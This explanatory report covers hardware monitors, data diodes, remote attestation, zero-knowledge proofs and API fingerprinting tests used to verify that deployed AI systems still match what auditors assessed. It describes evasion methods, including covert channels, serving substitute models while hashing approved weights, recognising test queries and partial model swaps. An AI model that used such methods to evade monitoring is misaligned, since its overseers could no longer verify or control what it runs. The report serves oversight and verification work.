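# Hardware monitors and data diodes for detecting changes to AI systems without leaking information

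## Why assessments of AI systems expire, and why monitoring them is sensitive

A hardware change monitor is a device that tells an outside party when an AI system no longer matches the version that someone assessed. Suppose an auditor tests an AI model for a month and then approves a data centre to run it for customers. A week later, the same chips could be training a different model that no auditor has seen, with no visible change to the building. The auditor could ask for a full record of what the chips do, but it would contain the company's most valuable secrets. Researchers have therefore proposed small devices that would sit inside the data centre and be open to inspection by both sides. These would send out very little information, in the strictest case only whether the approved arrangement still holds.

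The operator is the company or state that runs the AI hardware and has secrets to protect. The verifier is the outside party, such as an auditor or a treaty partner, that wants to know whether a past assessment still holds. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the two the Prover and the Verifier, terms from computer security. In their account, the operator may be a private firm or a government that answers for the firms on its territory, and the verifier may be a government body or an independent organisation.

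### What runs inside an AI data centre

A modern AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model produces for a given input. Training sets the weights by running examples through the model, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, adjusting the weights to reduce the error, and repeating this many times. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a finished model, usually with a narrower set of examples. It can teach the model a company's house style or remove its safeguards. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a customer's text. It leaves the weights unchanged, and it is the only one of these processes that an approval to serve a model covers.

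Customers never use the weights alone. The operator adds a system prompt (standing instructions placed before each user's message), filters that block certain inputs and outputs, and often tools such as web search.

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, are chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Training and inference both consist mostly of such multiplications, so an operator can switch an accelerator from one to the other by loading different software. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cited a leading developer that used more than 100,000 H100s for training, and reported that the computation in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. They consider hardware a good place for oversight because chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers,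 while anyone can copy data and algorithms.

Thousands of accelerators can train one model only if they constantly exchange intermediate results, so a data centre connects its chips with a very fast internal network, called the back-end or east-west network. A separate front-end or north-south network links the building to the outside world and carries customers' questions and answers. A training run can go on for weeks with little traffic across that outer boundary, until somebody copies the finished weights out. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a recording device for the outer boundary. They acknowledge that it would not directly prevent hidden work, but would make it hard to carry the results away.

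### What can change, and how fast

An assessment depends on stated facts about the system, called its validity conditions. Each change below can make one of them false. The times are orders of magnitude for the change itself and exclude preparation.

| What changes | Example | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through new training | The operator trains a large model from scratch | Months, on thousands of accelerators |
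| Weights, through fine-tuning | Extra training removes the model's refusals | Hours to days, on far fewer accelerators |
| Weights, through substitution | The operator loads another model in place of the approved one | Minutes |
| System prompt | New standing instructions permit a topic that the old ones ruled out | Seconds |
| Filters | A filter blocks only the most blatant requests, where it used to block doubtful ones | Seconds |
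| Tools | The model gains the ability to run code | Seconds to minutes |
| Use of the chips | Half the accelerators move from inference to training | Minutes to hours |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "configuration drift" for changes to an AI system that leave the model's weights fixed. Their examples are routine changes, such as enabling a tool, relaxing a filter's threshold, or sending some users' requests to a different model at certain hours. An auditor could therefore report accurately on the system they tested while other customers were using a different one. They think an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want the parts that change faster to be checked more often. A company's governance would be reviewed every six or twelve months, a new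 release or serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated tools would monitor the configuration continuously.

The fastest changes to make also leave the least physical evidence. Baker and colleagues confine their study to work that occupies thousands of accelerators for months, and they doubt that power sensors could detect small jobs, which might fall within the margin of error. Relaxing a filter may mean changing only one number. Brundage and colleagues report little research on whether an outsider could reliably detect a new system prompt or filter. Some emerging techniques for detecting altered weights work by querying the model, but no one has established their limits. A data centre's switch from inference to large-scale training is therefore about the easiest change for hardware monitors to detect, and an edited prompt is among the hardest.

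### The transparency–security trade-off

Arms control faced the problem of inspections revealing secrets long before AI. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom sign agreements to limit arms because inspection reveals too much. Such agreements would leave both sides richer, and a state could prove its good faith by letting inspectors go anywhere, but an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

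In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it, and τ is the probability that monitoring catches an attempt in a given period. If τ is below a certain minimum, the first state does better to cheat. That minimum is higher when the forbidden capability is quick to build or decisive once built. There is also a maximum, because closer monitoring gives the watching state more military knowledge, and past some point that state does better to exploit the knowledge than to keep the agreement. Where a state's own spying cannot assure it of compliance, a deal is possible only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum. If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

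The model assumes that a secret programme becomes public as soon as it succeeds, because the newly armed state wants to bargain from strength. An attempt therefore comes to light with probability λ + τ(1 − λ), where λ is the chance that it succeeds in that period. This assumption fits AI badly, because a company that quietly loosens a filter to please its customers has no reason to announce it. The chance of exposure is then just τ, so, other things equal, the monitoring has to be better than the model implies.

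Historical cases show what makes the trade-off mild or severe. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count in dockyards. They failed to limit aircraft because factories for civilian planes could switch to making military ones. Only intrusive inspections would have worked, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. The trade-off was more severe in Iraq after the Gulf War. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and keeping him alive. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and American officials interpreted the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

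Coe and Vaynman describe such secrets as "colocated" with the thing under inspection. They expect inspection to be difficult where secrets are close by and where the forbidden activity is small, quick or easy to mistake for a permitted one. By those criteria, an AI data centre is much more like the aircraft factory than the dockyard, because the same chips do the permitted and the forbidden work and the evidence contains the secrets. A full check of the kind Baker and colleagues describe would use model weights, training code, training data and records of use. These include most of what a competitor would want to steal, as well as customers' private messages. Baker and colleagues consider the ownership and location of data centres much less sensitive, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

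A more hopeful precedent is the 1980s treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept the same from Soviet inspectors. The later proposal opened a single production facility and put a sensor there to show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles. Proposed AI change monitors would play a similar role in a data centre, detecting changes to an AI system without leaking information about it.

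A neutral inspector who sees everything and reports only "compliant" or "not compliant" could in principle do the same job. Coe and Vaynman doubt that this works well in practice, because each side may suspect the inspector of bias or expect the other side's spies to obtain the findings. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it would be extremely difficult to find an inspector that all the major powers trust, and propose using hardware instead. Better sensors can sometimes make inspectors unnecessary. Coe and Vaynman argue that the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded, after a similar negotiation in 1964 had failed, because satellites by then let each superpower check the other from outside. But better monitoring technology does not always make an agreement easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a study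 of how technologies such as small satellites and AI affect arms control, points out that a state can also use the information it gathers for military advantage.

### Two fears about leaks

The operator and the verifier each worry about a different leak.

The operator fears that the verifier's device, which sits where weights and customers' messages pass, might send out more than the two sides agreed. Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, a network tap (a device that copies the traffic on a cable) or a power sensor could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Sabotage is a risk because a connection that carries reports out may also carry commands in. Even an honestly built device can leak if the timing or wording of its reports varies with the secret data. O'Gara and colleagues also raise the concern that governments could use monitoring hardware to widen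 surveillance of their citizens.

The verifier fears that the operator, who controls the building and employs the staff, could run undeclared work on the monitored chips and smuggle the results out. The operator might use a covert channel, which carries information through a feature not meant for it. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of an optical fibre that officially signals by brightness alone. If the observer measures only brightness, a sender can encode a second message in the light's polarisation. Someone could also hide data in the padding that fills out short network packets.

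Cankaya and colleagues address both fears in the requirements for their device. The operator must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in the monitored traffic, and the verifier must not be able to extract proprietary information from the device. These requirements conflict because a device that records more makes concealment harder but also holds more information that could be stolen. Letting the operator screen every outgoing report would ease concerns about extraction, but it would also let the operator doctor the reports. The two sides need an arrangement in which the operator can read everything that leaves the device but cannot change it.

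### Assurance levels and the proposal for change detection

The less a verifier is willing to take on trust, the more of this machinery it needs. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors do | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks, mainly through the interface that customers' software uses | Most of what the company tells them |
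| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months on systems and company practices, read internal documents, interview staff, and check that the model under test is the deployed one | That their samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Stay for years, with full access to the models and a continuous view of training runs and deployments | That the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
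| AAL-4, very high | Verify continuously on the assumption that a well-resourced company may try to cheat, using hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little, chiefly that nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

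Continuous monitoring is unavoidable at those levels because the auditors' conclusions would cover every day of the audit period. A typical AAL-1 conclusion is that auditors found no evidence of some dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. Later changes to the system can make that conclusion less useful, but not false. A typical AAL-3 conclusion is that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size during the period, which auditors could not support if they left even a few weeks unmonitored. At AAL-4, auditors must also discover a violation before it does serious harm, and they cannot assume their instruments are trustworthy. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to attack the monitors.

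To make the upper levels possible, they call for research on change-detection infrastructure, which would signal when a system changes in a way that could invalidate an earlier assessment and transmit nothing else. They name two main components, data diodes and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs). A data diode is a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. It could continuously send out a small amount of information, of a kind negotiated beforehand, and nobody could use it to send malicious commands back into the servers. A FlexHEG, as Petrie and colleagues propose it, is an auditable processor that shares a tamper-protected enclosure with the AI chip and can inspect the chip's inputs and outputs. In the data-centre case, the processor could check whether the chips were still running the audited model, and the diode could send the result outside.

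Brundage and colleagues present the proposal as a research priority, well short of a design, and describe it alongside other approaches. One is a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an operator prove a statement about private data without revealing anything else, but it still requires too much computation for practical use at scale. Another, which needs no new technology, is for auditors to work permanently inside the company with at least an employee's access, as American supervisors do at the largest financial institutions and at nuclear power plants. Resident auditors would understand things that no sensor can detect, but they would also see the company's secrets. That may be tolerable between a company and a regulator in its own country, but it is usually not tolerable between rival states, where the case for hardware is strongest.

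## What a change signal has to prove

A change signal is a message that tells the verifier whether a validity condition still holds. The operator could simply send an assurance to that effect, but rival states and wary auditors want evidence behind it. Producing the evidence takes five steps:

1. Fix the assessed state, by recording exactly which weights, prompts, filters and tools the assessment covered.
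2. Observe the system that is running now.
3. Compare it with the record.
4. Report the result to the verifier and keep everything else back.
5. Reassess, if the comparison has turned up a change that matters.

Cryptographic methods can record and compare almost perfectly. Observation is much harder, because the operator controls the machines and may show the observer something other than what customers get. Nobody has yet settled which changes should lead to a new assessment.

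### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct two files that share one. A verifier who keeps the hash can therefore recognise the assessed file later without ever having a copy of it.

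A short string that fixes data in this way is called a commitment. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for auditing AI systems by cryptographic proof, distinguishes two properties. A commitment is binding if the operator cannot alter the data afterwards, and hiding if the verifier cannot learn the data from it. A plain hash is binding, but it hides only data that is hard to guess. Nobody can guess a terabyte of weights, but a filter threshold might be a number between 0 and 1 with two decimals, in which case the verifier can hash all 101 candidates and see which one matches. The usual remedy is for the operator to attach a long secret random number to the data before hashing it.

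Checking any part of a huge file against a single hash means reading the whole file. A Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes, avoids this. Suppose the weights occupy 1 TiB, or 2^40 bytes, enough for about 550 billion numbers at two bytes each. The operator splits the file into blocks of 4 MiB (2^22 bytes), which gives 2^40 / 2^22 = 2^18, or 262,144 blocks, and hashes each one. These hashes are the leaves of the tree. The operator then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves the number of hashes. After 18 rounds of this, one hash remains, called the root, and the verifier keeps it. Changing any block changes its leaf, then the hash above the leaf, and so on up to the root.

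To prove that one block belongs to the committed file, the operator supplies the block and 576 bytes of hashes, one 32-byte neighbouring hash for each of the 18 levels. The verifier hashes the block, then at each level joins the result to the neighbouring hash and hashes again. After 18 rounds, the result should match the root.

Spot checks of this kind catch widespread changes far more reliably than small ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to detect model changes from outside, notes that fine-tuning typically affects all of a model's weights, so checking almost any block would reveal it. If the operator has altered only 1% of the blocks, 300 random checks miss the change with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. If only one block has changed, 300 checks find it about once in 870 attempts, and only recomputing the whole root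 is certain to detect it. Each check also exposes 4 MiB of secret weights to whoever carries it out, which is a good reason to run the checks inside a device that both sides have inspected and to send out only the result.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show that the system is running that file. An operator could keep the approved weights on a disk, hash them whenever the verifier asks, and serve customers with something else. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall that Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory tests and changed the engine's performance during them. Ordinary logs don't solve this problem. Amazon's Bedrock service can record the input and output of every request, but, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out, such a log shows that a call took place, not which weights produced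 the output.

Even an honest hash of the weights in use can't detect changes to the rest of the system. In 2025, the chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with a modified system prompt three times. Its developer, xAI, attributed two of the changes to rogue employees, and the third came from a bad update. A hash of the weights would have stayed the same each time. It would probably also have stayed the same during the infrastructure faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude that year. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that these faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. A hash can also miss fine-tuning done with LoRA, a popular method that trains small extra matrices, because an operator can store these in a separate file and load them alongside the unchanged weights.

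The operator can also commit to the prompt, the filter settings and the list of tools. That makes the record more complete, but the verifier still needs evidence about the machine.

### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a chip signs a record of which software the machine has loaded. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret signing key and vouches for the matching public key. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before handing over control, and the chip stores the hashes where later software cannot overwrite them. The verifier then sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the stored hashes, and the verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. The random number shows that the answer is not a recording of an earlier one. A verifier on the receiving end of a one-way link cannot send a random number, so the system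 needs another way to show that the answer is fresh.

Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor whose memory neither the operating system nor the data centre's staff can read. The operator can load the weights, prompt and filters into the TEE, and the attested program can hash them as they load and add the hashes to the signed statement. Without these hashes, the verifier learns which inference software is running but not which model.

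*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that also runs the auditor's tests inside a TEE, so the auditor can't see the weights and the company can't see the test questions. Users can later check that the model they are using is the one that passed. The same mechanism therefore covers the first two steps of the chain, recording the assessed state and identifying the running one.

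Attestation is closer to everyday use than any other method that gives evidence about the machine itself. Google's Private AI Compute service issues credentials to a server only after checking its attestation, according to noze. In June 2025, Anthropic and the company Pattern Labs published a similar scheme, in which a server receives decryption keys only if its start-up measurements match, but they called it an early sketch. Attestation has been used less in audits. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used secure enclaves on Nvidia H100s so that neither side had to expose its data, but only on small systems outside production. Attestation seems to slow a service only slightly. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), which describes a design for AI services on blockchains that combines attested H100s with occasional cryptographic spot checks,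 reports 99% of the throughput of a conventional service, though only in simulation.

This convenience requires trusting the chip. Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it promises for the H100, and an operator with the chip in its own building is well placed to attempt them. An attestation also covers only the machine that signs it, so even a verifier with many valid attestations doesn't know what other machines are doing unless it also has an independent count of the chips.

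### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't need to trust any of the operator's hardware. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights and then attaches to a response a proof that those weights produced it, without revealing them. Scaramuzza and colleagues write the statement to prove as

C(x, w) = y

where x is the public input, such as a user's prompt, w is the secret, here the weights, and y is the public output. C is the computation, rewritten as a long sequence of additions and multiplications on whole numbers modulo a large prime p. The proof shows that the operator knows a w that satisfies the equation. Since this w must also match the commitment, another model's weights will not do.

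The proof can be much shorter than the computation because a test of a polynomial at one random point can replace a check of every step. The operator encodes the record of every step as a polynomial and commits to it. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a test at one random point out of p misses a false polynomial with a probability of at most d/p, which is negligible when p is vastly larger than d. Some operations in a neural network, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, are neither additions nor multiplications. For these, the operator uses a table of correct input–output pairs and proves that every pair in the record appears in it. The verifier would normally choose the random point, but the operator can instead derive it from a hash of the exchange so far. The proof then needs no questions from outside, which suits a one-way link.

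Such proofs have stayed out of use because they take so much computation. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved complete answers from GPT-2 and Gemma 3 at 174 and 86 tokens a minute respectively (a token is a word or part of one), and a verifier could check them in under four seconds. In August 2026, the start-up Attestable reported 53 tokens a second on a single H100 for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights. However, noze observes that the company had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the measurement.

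In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a response came from a committed model. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-weight model, at 110 tokens a second on one H100. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the code is open and the overhead is 70 to 95 times. MoE stands for "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the weights.

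Brundage and colleagues judged in January that zero-knowledge proofs needed too much computation to use at scale. FlashProve shows that they can handle a very large model, but few companies would pay that overhead on every answer, though they might pay it on a sample. If the overhead is a multiple of the ordinary cost of inference, proving one response in a thousand adds 7 to 10% to the bill. The verifier would have to choose the responses after the operator had sent them, so that the operator could not use the approved model only for the ones it expected to prove.

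Other schemes sample the computation itself. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) replace the full proof with lightweight checks on samples. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a system in which the operator commits to the model's intermediate results in Merkle trees, an unpredictable random function picks positions in them, and any verifier can rerun the computation at those positions. One honest verifier is enough to catch cheating with very high probability. However, each verifier must be able to run the model, which a company with secret weights will not readily allow.

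A valid proof still leaves much unverified. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier proof systems for language models cover only the model's own computation for a single inference. Agents, AI systems that take actions through tools, also depend on what those tools return, so a dishonest provider could steer a genuine model by fabricating a search result. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical means of verification exists, so rules that single out models by the amount of computation used to train them rely on self-reporting. An operator could supply a valid proof for every answer it gives customers while training an undeclared model on other chips.

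### Which changes matter

If a monitor reliably reported every change in a hash, the verifier would soon stop reading the reports, because many would describe changes that don't affect the model's answers. For example, applying a security patch to the inference software or saving the same weights in another file format changes a hash but leaves the answers the same. The operator can also connect the approved model to laboratory equipment, or sell it to an entirely new kind of customer, without changing the hash of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, stress that the same model can behave very differently from one application to another, which makes it hard to assign the model a risk of its own.

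A change is material if it is big enough to undermine the assessment. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, shows how a regulator has tried to define such changes. Companies that sign it must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. They must update their report if one of these conditions occurs, or if the model's capabilities or use change "materially". The examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computation during inference and new integrations into other systems. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, unless their capabilities and behaviour have stayed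 the same.

Hardware could detect some of these changes. Further training changes the weights, and a new tool changes the hash of the tool list, if the operator has committed to one. New integrations often happen on a customer's premises, where a monitor in the data centre would not detect them. A report can also become obsolete without any change to the system, because better test methods have shown the earlier tests to be unreliable.

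Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way the company offers the model to users, and define which changes count as material. A material change would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until someone has reviewed it. A simpler variant gives the certificate an expiry date. Certified organisations in information security already have to keep their controls working continuously, and an aviation company has to apply for an amendment when changes in its activities mean that it no longer meets the requirements.

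AI has no agreed definition of a material change. Brundage and colleagues find no consensus on what should trigger recertification, for example how large a change in capability would have to be. Financial auditors have materiality thresholds, and they can measure an accounting error in money. There is no comparable single figure for a model that has become slightly better at chemistry and slightly worse at refusing requests. AI systems also change much more often than products in other regulated industries, and their behaviour can drift so gradually that no single update looks important. If the threshold were low, auditors would have to retest every week, but a high threshold would let small changes add up unnoticed.

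Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change, which helps with the workload but leaves the threshold undecided. They also want companies to tell auditors about changes in advance, which suggests a workable routine. The auditor examines an update before its release, and the two sides add its hash to a list of permitted states. The monitor then reports only departures from the list, so harmless patches cause no alarms, provided the auditor can keep up with the company's release schedule. For fine-tuned models, the auditor could compare safety measurements before and after the training, as Tlaie and Farrell describe, but someone still has to decide how much worse a score may get.

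### Signals that need no hardware

A verifier can also collect evidence by sending requests to the model's public interface (its API) and studying the answers, which requires neither a device in the data centre nor the operator's permission. Researchers call this black-box testing when the tester sees only the returned text. A fingerprint uses characteristic features of the replies to identify which model is answering, while a change test compares an endpoint (one provider's version of one model) with its own earlier behaviour.

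*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used fingerprints to test unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed the check and three more deviated substantially from the official models. So substitution is a current problem, at least among disreputable resellers.

The most sensitive change test relies on slightly more than text. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and requested one token in reply. The log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because other users' requests share the chip. The researchers therefore averaged each token's value over repeated requests and calculated

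S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

where a_i and b_i are the averages for token i before and after, and n is the number of tokens. To find out whether S was suspiciously large, they shuffled the pooled measurements into two random groups many times and counted how often chance alone produced as large a difference.

In a trial on 290 altered versions of five small models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA changes were much harder to detect because, in one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. Hourly queries to 189 public endpoints over more than four months then found 37 apparent changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details.

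Log probabilities also reveal too much about a model. Other researchers have used them to recover a proprietary model's internal dimensions and one of its layers. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned log probabilities.

B3IT, the test that Chauvin and colleagues published in 2026, needs only the model's text output. It runs the model at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. A small change to the weights usually has no visible effect at this setting, because the same token stays most probable. But for some inputs two tokens are tied, and the answer varies between them. The slightest change breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. In their analysis, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test falls to zero if one token leads and grows without limit if two or more tie.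 Exact ties would be extremely rare if computers didn't round their numbers. With rounding, the researchers found suitable inputs for about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints.

Setting up the test involves sending many short prompts three times each, keeping five that produce varying answers, and recording 50 answers to each of these. A later check takes three new answers per prompt. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, all three will match by chance one time in four. Relying on a single prompt would therefore cause frequent false alarms, so the test averages over all five. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI confirmed one of them in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to an entirely different model with 14 billion.

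A provider can make detection harder by swapping models for only some of the requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest configuration changes, such as a different temperature or a default system prompt, tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the test first corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers that remain more than three standard deviations too surprising. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it raised false alarms on honest endpoints at most 7% of the time. An older test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), had been tried on complete replacements and fine-tuned models.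 It detected none of these partial substitutions once its threshold allowed for honest variation.

| Test | What the tester needs | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking (2025) | Log probabilities for one token | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Light LoRA fine-tuning; most endpoints, which return no log probabilities |
| B3IT (2026) | Text only | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | About a quarter of endpoints, where it finds no tied inputs; models that hide the start of their output |
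| API-TAIL (2026) | Text, and a copy of the advertised model's weights | Under $0.16 per audit, plus a few minutes on one accelerator | In one setting, the previous release of the same model, even at 25% of requests |

The yearly costs assume the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At those prices, monitoring hundreds of endpoints is affordable, and a black-box test is a good way to trigger a fuller investigation. But the tests don't show what has changed. Log-probability tracking reacts to both new models and new server software. API-TAIL treats a default system prompt as legitimate variation and corrects for it, which builds in a judgment about which changes are material. That suits a customer who wants the advertised model, but not an auditor whose approval depended on the old prompt.

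*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes further ways an operator could deceive a tester. It could recognise test queries and answer them with the proper model, or mix answers from both models at random. Hourly requests consisting of the letter "x" would be easy to recognise. The paper suggests TEEs as a stronger safeguard. Providers can also block a test unintentionally. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through the gateway OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token queries by that route. Requests to a public interface also cannot reach a model that the company uses only internally, or a training run on the same chips.

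## Data diodes and what a one-way link guarantees

A device inside the data centre can observe internal models and training runs that requests to a public interface never reach. It needs to send reports out of the building without letting commands in, and a data diode allows this because it has no return path. The diode's direction determines what it protects. A diode that points outward blocks incoming commands but does not limit what the monitor's reports contain.

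### How the hardware works

Fibre-optic network equipment usually connects two machines with a pair of glass fibres, one for each direction. Each machine has a transmitter, which turns electrical signals into light, and a receiver, which turns light back into electrical signals. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), a report for Australia's defence research organisation, describes a diode made by leaving out one fibre. The sending machine's transmitter is connected to the receiving machine's receiver, but no fibre runs in the other direction. The sending equipment needs to detect incoming light to work, so the design includes a third transmitter that only supplies the sending machine's receiver with a steady signal carrying no data.

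Commercial products also disable or remove the parts that a one-way link does not need. *Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode* (Fernández Otero, 2024) describes a product whose sending module can only transmit and whose receiving module can only receive. The Arbit diode is a small plug-in receiver with a light sensor and no light source. According to Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (2025), it contains no software and converts the light into an electrical signal without interpreting the data.

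An inspector can check by eye most of what makes the link one-way. According to Stevens, the two facts to verify are that no fibre runs back and that nobody has replaced the light sensor with a part that can also emit light. If both are true, even malicious software on both machines cannot send data backwards. A backward signal needs a light source at the far end and a sensor at the near end. An operator whose diode sends data out to a verifier could therefore rule out a backward signal by checking that the transmitter in its own building has no light sensor, whatever the verifier has installed at the other end.

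A product called a data diode may not be strictly one-way. Airbus (2025) sells a "software data diode" that returns status codes to the sender so that users can see whether a transfer succeeded. If a data centre used this product for an outward link, those codes would be incoming data.

Most network protocols depend on replies. TCP, which carries most email and web traffic, opens with an exchange of messages and then requires the receiver to acknowledge the data, so a TCP connection across a diode would never open. The usual solution is to put a proxy, a go-between computer, on each side. The sending proxy answers the machines on its own side as if it were the final destination, then extracts the content and sends it across in a format that needs no reply, such as UDP. The receiving proxy opens a new connection on the far side and passes the content on. NetWall has proxies for email and several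 industrial protocols. It also removes the senders' network addresses so that the receiving side cannot map the sending network.

A change monitor could do without most of this software because it has only one short message to send and can produce it in a one-way format from the start. Both parties would then have much less code to inspect.

### From classified networks to certified products

Militaries needed a way to import data into their networks without letting secrets out. Stevens traces the research back to a 1988 paper on "digital diodes". Route Fifty's *Network security's one-way data street* (2005) describes a reviewer using a $30,000 diode to copy files between two test networks, one modelled on the US Defense Department's unclassified network and the other on its secret one. Industrial companies often use diodes in the opposite direction. A factory's control network sends measurements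 to the head office, and an attacker who has broken into the office network cannot reach the factory's controllers through the diode. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems gives the example of a nuclear plant that exports its logs for analysis elsewhere.

Current devices are fast. NetWall comes in versions for 1, 10 and 25 gigabits per second, the Arbit diode runs at 10, and the Dutch manufacturer Fox-IT advertises 1 to 10 for its DataDiode.

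Some diodes also hold the highest grade available under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. Its Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, measure how rigorously evaluators examined a product, not how much protection it provides. In February 2026, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2026), certified the Arbit diode at EAL7 for five years. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Wesselingh, 2023) gives the level of Fox's hardware as EAL7+, where the plus means some additional requirements. NetWall, which includes a lot of software, aims for EAL4+. A diode can reach the top level because there is so little to examine. BSI notes that the Arbit device has no configuration interface, return values or error messages.

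In April 2026, the Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Approval of Data Diode 10GbE, Standard, Core and Ruggedized variants* cleared the Arbit diode for information up to Cosmic Top Secret, NATO's highest classification. But an approved device can still be part of an insecure installation. NATO's catalogue entry, *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE*, requires a separate security accreditation for each installation.

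Rival states would be less able to rely on these certificates. The international recognition agreement covers the Arbit certificate only up to EAL2, and the European agreement covers it only up to EAL4. A country other than Germany that wants the full assurance of EAL7 would probably have to conduct its own examination.

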